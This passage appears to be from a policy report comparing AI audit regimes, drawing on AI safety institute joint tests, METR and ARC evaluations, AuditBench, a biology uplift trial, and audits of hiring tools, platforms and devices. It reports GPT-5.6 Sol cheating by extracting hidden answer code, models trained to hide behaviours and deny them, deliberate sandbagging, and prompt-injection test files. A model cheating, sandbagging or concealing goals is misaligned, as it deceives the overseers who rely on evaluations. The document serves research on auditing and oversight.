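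Small numbers also affect back-checks. If a public body repeated one in five whole audits, chosen at random, an auditor that did four audits a year would have a 41% chance of not being checked that year. Repeating a fifth of the tests within every audit would be better.

Repeating an auditor's test is a useful check only if two honest teams testing the same thing get the same answer. In Gujarat, the colleges used the same technology and standard procedures as the auditors, and the law set the limits. AI evaluators have far fewer standard procedures and legal limits to rely on.

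### When honest testers disagree

In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published a pilot in which American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute scored the model at 89.9% and the American institute scored it at 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. In a test of pathogen questions, a similar error could allow a filter that lets some harmful answers through to pass, for example if the software counted replies that hit the length limit as refusals.

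On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the British institute's score for the model was 73.3, the Singaporean institute's 77.5 and the American institute's 82.7. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their instructions, while the others had kept theirs basic. None of the institutes had made a mistake, and they learned more from reporting how the scores varied with the method than they could have from any single score.

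The network has since run two more exercises. Its second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third in full. That exercise covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. One part tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two models acted as agents and two others judged their behaviour. People then marked the results themselves and counted how often they disagreed with the judging models.

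The testers also had to decide what counted as safe. In some tasks, a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction, like the referral letter in the triage example. An agent failed if it obeyed the instruction, but also if it refused the whole task, because the user's request was harmless. A hospital would probably agree, since a triage assistant that rejects every odd-looking letter leaves patients unranked. A tester interested only in security might have counted the refusal as a pass.

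These exercises also give regulators useful practice. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three network members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The office now has to judge developers' evaluations under the AI Act.

#### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its attempt to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely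 on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range that the tasks measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable because the model did not do the assigned task. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat, so this method could underestimate what it can do. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores OpenAI supplied.

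METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Disclosing these terms makes the report more trustworthy, but another evaluator could have signed the same agreement without mentioning it.

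#### Two scores for Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on the organisation's own benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games under two test set-ups. The standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other also used features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% in the one with OpenAI's features. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with those features.

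OpenAI had already described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When it launched Astra, OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9%, the best result from its own set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up.

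Both of Astra's scores are correct. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models, while the other set-up shows what Astra can do with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores, clearly labelled.

An auditor checking a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability should test the model in the set-up where it performs best, because a malicious user can choose the same set-up. If a developer tested its model on pathogen questions in a weak set-up but sold it with a much stronger one, all its published results could be accurate and the claim could still be false.

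### Searching for a planted flaw

Testers who agree on a method may all miss the same problem. To find out how much auditors miss, researchers can plant a flaw in a model and ask someone else to look for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had teams search a model for an objective that its trainers had hidden.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a repeatable test of whether an auditor can find a model's hidden behaviour. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained the models not to confess when asked. The auditor was an AI agent that investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. They gave the agent different tools to see which ones helped.

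| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from a general-purpose automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that adjusts the model's internal workings to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a tool that generates many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Giving the auditing agent more access to the model did not reliably help. The most successful tool did not use the model's internals, and some tools that did made the agent perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a tool, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence.

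Real audits would be harder in some ways. This auditor knew that something was hidden in every model, and it could be wrong nine times without penalty. An auditor who accused a real developer on that basis would soon lose credibility. But the agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and an expert team with several months might make much better use of the audited models' internals. Such a team could also read training records and interview staff, which the experiment didn't cover. The success rates therefore don't reliably predict how human auditors would perform, but they are good evidence that a legal right of access achieves little unless the auditor knows how to use it.

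Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked human auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The auditors classified one of five models correctly, and two of five after they got more access.

### A direct test of the laboratory claim

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a laboratory, whereas most evaluations of biological danger ask a model questions. The study randomly assigned 153 adults recruited around Boston, each with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 participants had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked without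 human guidance on tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus.

Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). This result alone seems to support the laboratory claim, but the group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

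That range is too wide to settle the claim. In the earlier example, one auditor counts a 10% improvement as material help and the other counts only a 50% improvement. If they applied these limits to the success rate, the developer would fail under the first and pass under the second based on the best estimate, but the full range allows for a pass or a fail under either limit. More data would narrow the range but would not determine which limit applies.

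The trial was too small because the work proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard calculation suggests that raising that chance to 90% would take roughly 900 participants.

Even a study with 153 participants was expensive. They attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. If they earned $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $450,000, as much as an entire AAL-1 audit might cost. The study also needed a secure laboratory, supplies, and staff to assess the samples.

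The available models changed during the trial. When it began in June 2025, participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The results appeared in February 2026, and by September OpenAI had released Astra. A developer could not use this trial to support the laboratory claim for Astra, and a new trial of the same length would finish after many customers had started using the model. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

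The trial is still a good example of a checkable study. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model. The team lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions had ended, but did so before learning which group each participant belonged to, and disclosed the change. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

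Half of the participants came from biological fields, though most had very little experience, so the result concerns what the models can do for people with some scientific background. Because the models ran without their safety classifiers, the result does not show whether a commercial product's filters work.

### Independence, access and method under either design

None of these experiments compares risk tiers with sector regulation. The Gujarat results are a warning about both, because providers that need a notified body usually choose their own under both the AI Act and the EU's medical device law. The FDA avoids this problem by assigning its own reviewers. Device makers pay fees towards the agency's work, but they can't replace a reviewer who finds a fault. But FDA reviewers seldom repeat a company's tests, so device review lacks the back-checks that were part of the Gujarat reform.

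The EU's risk-tier law has the advantage on access to frontier models, because the AI Office can demand access while AISI has to ask for it. The AuditBench results suggest that the Office will also need people who examine models regularly. A medical device authority that looked inside a frontier model once every few years would probably learn little, which is a reason to concentrate this work in one body.

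Sector regulators are better placed to set a test method for products, as the FDA does when it agrees on a pass mark for updates. For frontier models, the AI Act lets the developer choose the test set-up and decide how to score cheating. A standard could, without prescribing every test, require developers to test with the strongest set-up available to any customer, report how the result changes under other reasonable choices, and keep the transcripts for an auditor to rescore.

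Researchers could compare the two designs more directly by planting known faults in several AI products and giving the same files to notified bodies and FDA reviewers. The number of faults each group found would be much better evidence than the text of their rules. But this would work only for products such as the triage assistant, not for the underlying model.

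## Classification exercises and surveys: how clear the tiers are and how ready the regulators

The EU's high-risk rules apply only to systems in the high-risk tier, and in most cases the provider decides whether its system belongs there. Researchers have tried to find out how hard this decision is by sorting systems into tiers themselves, or by asking lawyers, engineers and language models to do it. Their results concern applications such as the CV-screening tool and have little bearing on the frontier model underneath, whose tier depends mainly on training compute.

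### How many systems are high-risk

In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, later tested the draft AI Act on 106 systems. Its *AI Act* (2023) assessed whether each system was AI, whether the Act covered it, whether the Act banned it, and whether it was high-risk. The initiative judged 18% of the systems high-risk and 42% low-risk, and thought one system might be banned. It could not classify another 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

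The unclear cases were concentrated in certain kinds of work. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 for marketing were low-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. One cause of doubt was that the law requires companies to look for fraud and money laundering, and the draft did not settle whether software that does this counted as law enforcement.

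These figures are now mainly of historical interest. appliedAI took its examples from a public library of business uses, partly funded by the German economics ministry, so they were not a sample of the market. The final Act also added the exemptions in Article 6(3), which the 2023 exercise could not account for.

The appliedAI Institute, a related non-profit, repeated the exercise on a larger scale under the final Act, with money from Bavaria's digital ministry. For its *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), a program collected product descriptions for 628 German AI startups from the web. Five language models then assigned each product a tier by vote, and two human reviewers checked the result. Of the 559 startups classified, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. The institute concluded that the Commission's range does not apply to German AI startups.

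That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute counted companies. The institute placed each startup in the tier of its riskiest product, and the startups had about four uses of AI each. If every high-risk startup had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be about a quarter.

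The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exemptions because the Commission had not yet explained how to apply them, and it finished before legislators agreed on the Omnibus. Besides changing the deadlines, which was all the institute had expected, the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, so some of these startups may no longer be high-risk.

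The 69 startups that the reviewers could not classify may be more informative for auditing than the 142 in the high-risk tier. The reviewers had only what the companies had published, as a journalist or a rival would. One startup sold software that tracks people's movements for sports clubs and clinics, and the reviewers could not tell whether it could also identify individuals. Similarly, shift-planning software may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers and high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics, and companies seldom state which on their product pages. A fixed list of uses makes it easy for an outsider to classify a CV-screening tool, but for about one startup in nine the public information was not enough.

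### Whether people put the same system in the same tier

The appliedAI Institute reports 89.6% accuracy for its language models, meaning that reviewers kept the models' label for that share of startups. The reviewers saw the label before deciding, so the figure doesn't measure independent agreement. They moved 55 startups out of the high-risk tier and none into it. The models may have been too cautious, but reviewers who start from a suggested answer also tend to stay near it. The institute does not report how often the five models agreed with one another, or how often the two reviewers did.

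Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, came closer to a proper test. They recruited 16 people who work in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, and asked each to sort eight short descriptions of AI systems into the draft Act's four tiers. Four were obvious cases mentioned in the draft, such as a chatbot, and the other four came from academic articles about difficult cases. Participants classified half of them using the text of the law and half using a decision tree, a flow chart of up to 12 questions.

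The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if people agree no more often than they would by chance. By convention, a value above 0.8 is satisfactory and one between 0.67 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions.

| Participants | Obvious cases, law only | Obvious cases, decision tree | Hard cases, law only | Hard cases, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
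| Legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| No legal background | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Every value is below even the lower threshold. On the obvious cases, participants with a legal background gave the right tier in 71% of their answers without the tree and 79% with it. The sample was so small that this gain is a single answer, from 10 to 11 correct out of 14. On the hard cases, both groups were further apart with the tree than without it.

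Some of the disagreements would have had serious consequences. One system estimated an offender's risk of reoffending. Some participants classed it as a banned practice because they thought it exploited a vulnerable group, while others classed it as high-risk, which would have let the provider sell it.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much lawyers would disagree in practice. Participants spent only about a minute and a half on each case, and several said they needed to know more about a system's purpose and data. A lawyer with a week and the full technical file would surely do better. The draft has also changed since then. Even so, a provider that wanted the lower tier for a hard-to-classify product would have had little trouble finding someone with legal training to support that classification.

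#### Employees classifying their own systems

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) describes a study in which 78 employees of one global company with more than 100,000 staff classified real systems with an online tool. All three researchers work at Siemens. They watched 11 of the employees use the tool and let the other 67 use it alone.

Of those 67, 21 reported trouble with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether another EU product law covers their system and requires an outside assessment. The answer determines whether a system enters the high-risk tier through the product route, and answering properly can mean knowing about 20 different laws. The term "safety component" also caused difficulty, because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation defined it differently. An engineer who knew one definition could misread the other without noticing.

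This is also why the self-reports should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers did not publish the share of systems that employees put in the right tier, and someone who confidently misreads a question will report no trouble with it. Schnitzer and colleagues observed several participants misreading the questions about banned practices. The tool asked about their system's intended use, but they answered by imagining how someone might misuse it.

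Classification seems to need several kinds of expertise. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) sorted German AI projects under an early draft of the Act. Only the computer scientists recognised some of the high-risk cases, and only the legal scholar recognised others. Companies can also be unsure of their own role. In a survey for Arthur Cox's *Navigating the EU AI Act*, 25% of respondents did not know whether they were a provider or a deployer. Arthur Cox is a law firm that advises on the Act, and its respondents may not be typical.

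The many worked examples in the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 may have settled some of these cases. All the data in these studies predate the guidelines, so the experiment by Hanif and colleagues would be worth repeating with them.

### Language models as assessors

A regulator with thousands of files and few staff may want a language model to do the first reading. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a model-based system sorted invented scenarios into the Act's tiers. It found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. It was worse at separating the transparency tier from the lowest tier, which mostly covers whatever the other tiers leave out. Real products would probably be harder to classify, because a model wrote each scenario to fit a particular tier.

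*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) examined the next step, deciding whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A language model wrote 120 extracts of technical documentation for imaginary systems, including hiring and credit-scoring tools. Three of six annotators with legal training scored each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with one article of the Act. Agreement among them (alpha) was 0.651, well above anything in the tier experiment but just short of the level for tentative conclusions. For one credit-scoring system, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5. Two annotators, one consistently strict and the other lenient, accounted for much of the disagreement. Without them, alpha rose to 0.786.

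Ten language models then scored the same extracts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human score on all but seven extracts. The weakest, o3 mini, scored 54% of the extracts more leniently than the human median. All ten models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

An assessor that agrees with the experts could help an authority choose which files to read first, but it could not tell whether the files were true. The systems in the experiment did not exist, so the experts and the models could judge only whether the documents described adequate testing, and both could give a 5 to a provider that invented its test results.

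The law can also change faster than these tests. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a benchmark of questions about the Act, appeared in November but covers the law as it stood on 1 May and leaves out the Omnibus.

### Whether UK regulators have the skills

Under a sector-based approach, a company rarely has to work out its tier, but each regulator needs people who understand AI. There is little evidence on whether regulators have these people, and most of it comes from the regulators themselves.

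*Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 report from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, drew on interviews with people from across the country's regulators. Many regulators were at an early stage, according to the report, and they shared several obstacles: too little knowledge and skill, too little money, weak coordination, and difficulty managing change. The interviews took place before ChatGPT existed. Regulators also have a reason to stress their shortages, since they might get more money, but they have a reputation for competence to protect.

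In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee similarly judged that the £10 million the government had set aside to help regulators respond to AI was not enough.

Newer information should come from the regulators' plans. In early 2026, ministers asked 19 regulators to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year, according to DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*. UKTN's *Ministers call on regulators to enable safe AI adoption* (2026) reports that the plans were due by May and that the 19 included the data protection, competition and financial regulators. The ministers also asked them to remove unnecessary barriers to AI. A regulator could meet this request by speeding up approvals, without hiring anyone who can examine a model.

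The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) reports that all its members have given staff AI productivity tools, but using these tools does not by itself teach staff how to audit AI systems.

It would be more informative to give the regulators files with planted faults, the same test that could compare notified bodies with FDA reviewers.

### The market for AI assurance

Regulators can also rely on private firms. The UK government uses the term "AI assurance" for services that measure and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is, including much more than audits. In 2024 its science department published a study of this market, for which it had commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics (*Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*).

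The study estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK. The lawyer Tom Whittaker reports in *AI assurance the UK market and government actions DSIT report* that 84 of these specialised in it, up from 17 in a government study the year before. BCS's *What is AI assurance?* adds that the 524 firms employed about 12,600 people and contributed about £1 billion to the economy.

These numbers might encourage a government that hopes to rely on outside auditors, but they depend heavily on definitions. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* attributes a figure of 161 UK-based assurance firms to the same 2024 analysis. The forecasts vary almost as widely. BCS reports that the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if the government acts to help it grow, while techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* puts its potential at nearly £19 billion by the same year.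 TechUK is a trade association whose members include assurance firms, and DSIT wants the industry to grow, so both have reason to favour high estimates.

The trade association is less flattering to its own members about skills, which makes its account more believable. It describes a shortage of people who combine technical, legal, ethical and sector knowledge, and says the field has no agreed list of competences and no professional body to set standards. A hospital hiring an auditor for its triage assistant would therefore have no accepted qualification to ask for.

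The number of assurance firms is also a poor guide to how well frontier models can be tested. A company that writes AI policies for banks may count as an assurance firm, but it could not test the laboratory claim. techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* summarises the government's roadmap, which acknowledges that assurance firms know much less about the technology than developers do and have little commercial reason to invest in new tests for the most capable systems. The government responded with a fund to pay for such tests. Similar limits apply in defence, where Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, find that several factors hold back both supply and demand.

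### What experts think of third-party audits

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts who rated 27 measures for reducing risks from general-purpose models. The experts came from fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear risk. The three measures they rated highest were third-party audits before release, risk assessment before release, and incident reporting.

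The experts' comments were more guarded than their ratings. Several pointed out that many risks have no standard test, that an audit can be flawed or biased, and that tests before release may not predict what happens afterwards. Some thought audits were most useful for specific, well-defined risks, such as bias and biological weapons. By that reasoning, both the laboratory claim and the CV tool are good candidates for an audit. Several experts also doubted that governments had the expertise to carry out audits and preferred independent specialists.

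Ratings like these record what informed people expect. They cannot show that audits reduce harm, which would take something like the Gujarat experiment. They also depend on whether each expert was thinking of a brief AAL-1 audit or a much deeper one.

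## Audit and certification in operation: hiring tools, online platforms, medical devices and aircraft

Several existing regimes offer firmer evidence than expert opinion because companies have gone through their checks and others have examined the results. New York City's hiring law and American aircraft certification are sector rules. The EU's Digital Services Act sorts online services into tiers by number of users. Medical device law is a sector rule that also has risk tiers.

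### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor to examine the tool every year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the rate at which the tool selects that group by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 without breaking this law.

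Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives the output, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

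Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. A published audit might help a plaintiff in a discrimination case, and such a case could cost far more than the law's maximum penalty, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

The published audits were often uninformative. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find by November 2024, from 44 reports. Three firms wrote more than half of the reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios.

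Missing data made many of these ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.9. If another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues ran this kind of worst-case calculation on the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That figure fell to 28% when they assumed the applicants with missing data belonged to each group in the same proportions as everyone else.

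Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Some audits used invented data instead. In at least one, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the audit could not measure how the tool treats real people.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the department's work. The department had looked at 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department agreed to most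 of the Comptroller's recommendations, including one to ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

The Comptroller's staff were checking compliance with the law, so their findings do not show how many tools are biased. But they found many more problems than the first reviewers had, without testing any software. The most serious fault occurs before any audit, when the employer decides whether it needs one.

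### Annual audits of the largest online platforms

The Digital Services Act leaves less room for that decision. Its heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission designates individually. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report. The first 19 services that the Commission designated all published audits in 2024, though the platforms chose their own auditors. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

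For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The article of the law that sets out these options, reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), also requires the auditor to recommend specific fixes, with a timeframe, whenever the opinion is not positive. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion in 2024. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services covered received negative opinions.

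| Opinion on an obligation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These figures come from KPMG, which is one of the auditors. It found that platforms failed most often on notices telling people what was decided about content they had reported. Auditors gave a negative opinion on these notices in 43% of the 2025 reports.

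Compact interprets the change between the two years as improved compliance, which may be partly right. But the three shares add up to 100% in each year, so they apparently leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. If an auditor declined to judge an obligation that a platform had failed the year before, the negative share would fall even if the platform changed nothing.

#### Where the auditors gave no opinion

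*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that in the first round, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. The omitted provisions included the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to children or elections. The auditors explained that the Commission was already investigating the platforms on these points and might hold evidence they had not seen.

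This is a problem for an auditor, who could face legal claims if the Commission later reached the opposite conclusion. But the gaps leave the public without an independent opinion on the obligations that worry the regulator most. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that permits them, and points out that EY reported full cooperation from Facebook. An auditor could describe what it tested and found, and state that the Commission may know more.

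FTI Consulting gave opinions on X even while the Commission was investigating the company. FTI found that X had not properly assessed or reduced some of its systemic risks. In one case, X claimed it had assessed the risks from its use of data but never produced the assessment. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, then hired BDO for the second round of audits. BDO (2025) addressed its report to X's directors. Albert reports that BDO withheld its opinion on matters the Commission was investigating.

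X may have had other reasons for the change, and some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. Companies also sometimes keep critical auditors. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But X was free to replace an auditor that had found serious problems, and other auditors will have noticed.

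#### What the auditors tested

The Act bans advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors handled this for four platforms. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted a user's stated age as sufficient, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. EY reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but it gave no error rate and did not describe how it had checked.

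Holznagel traces such results to the auditors' contracts. EY agreed with Meta that EY would not interpret the law and that Meta would define any ambiguous terms, so EY often measured Facebook against Meta's own definitions. EY also stated that it gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, although the recommendation algorithm creates many of the risks the Act was meant to address.

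Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence tended to reach negative conclusions, while auditors who made unsupported claims reached positive ones. Four reports are too few to establish a general pattern. The researchers also had only the public versions, so EY may have run tests they could not see. But Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the reports for all nineteen services and found significant problems with how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

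Publication did make the weak points visible. Readers now know, for example, that Facebook interprets "timely" in one provision as 72 hours, and they can argue that this is too long. New York, by contrast, has no central collection of its hiring audits, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding them.

These audits will soon cover ChatGPT. The Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to public security. An auditor could reasonably ask whether that assessment covers help with pathogens. If the auditor follows the practice of the first two rounds, it will check that OpenAI has a process for assessing the risk, but it will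 not test the model.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA assigns its own reviewers, so a manufacturer cannot choose a lenient one. The evidence those reviewers receive is the weaker part of the process. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. The FDA may have seen unpublished data for some of the 226, but a hospital deciding whether to buy one of these devices could not see that data.

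*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 authorised devices, about 6%, had been recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that better testing beforehand might have caught some of the faults.

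Recall counts are an imperfect measure of safety, however, because a recall can be a minor software correction, and a device with no recalls may have few users to notice its mistakes. Most of the recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical trial, but so had most of the others. The recalls do show that the sector can find and correct faults after sale. This depends on doctors who can compare the software's answer with what turns out to be wrong with the patient.

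### PIP and the limits of announced visits

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that it had chosen and paid. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. Before the inspectors arrived, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland reviewed the company's quality system and design file, but never checked its business records or ordered tests on the implants. French officials uncovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had the implants.

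One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not comply. A French appeal court nonetheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU's current device law, adopted in 2017, does require some of these checks. Notified bodies must carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years and test a sample of products.

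The PIP case is a useful test of the AI Act because an AI company could commit a similar fraud by showing the assessor one model and giving customers another. The Act lets a notified body run extra tests of a high-risk AI system during its periodic audits, but does not require surprise visits. The equivalent of checking purchase records would be checking server logs, which show which version of a model answered customers' questions. The notified body would have to ask for those logs before it had any reason to suspect fraud.

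### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do much of the work of certifying aircraft, a process often held up as the model of expert sector regulation. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, Boeing chose and paid the engineers who checked the aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016.

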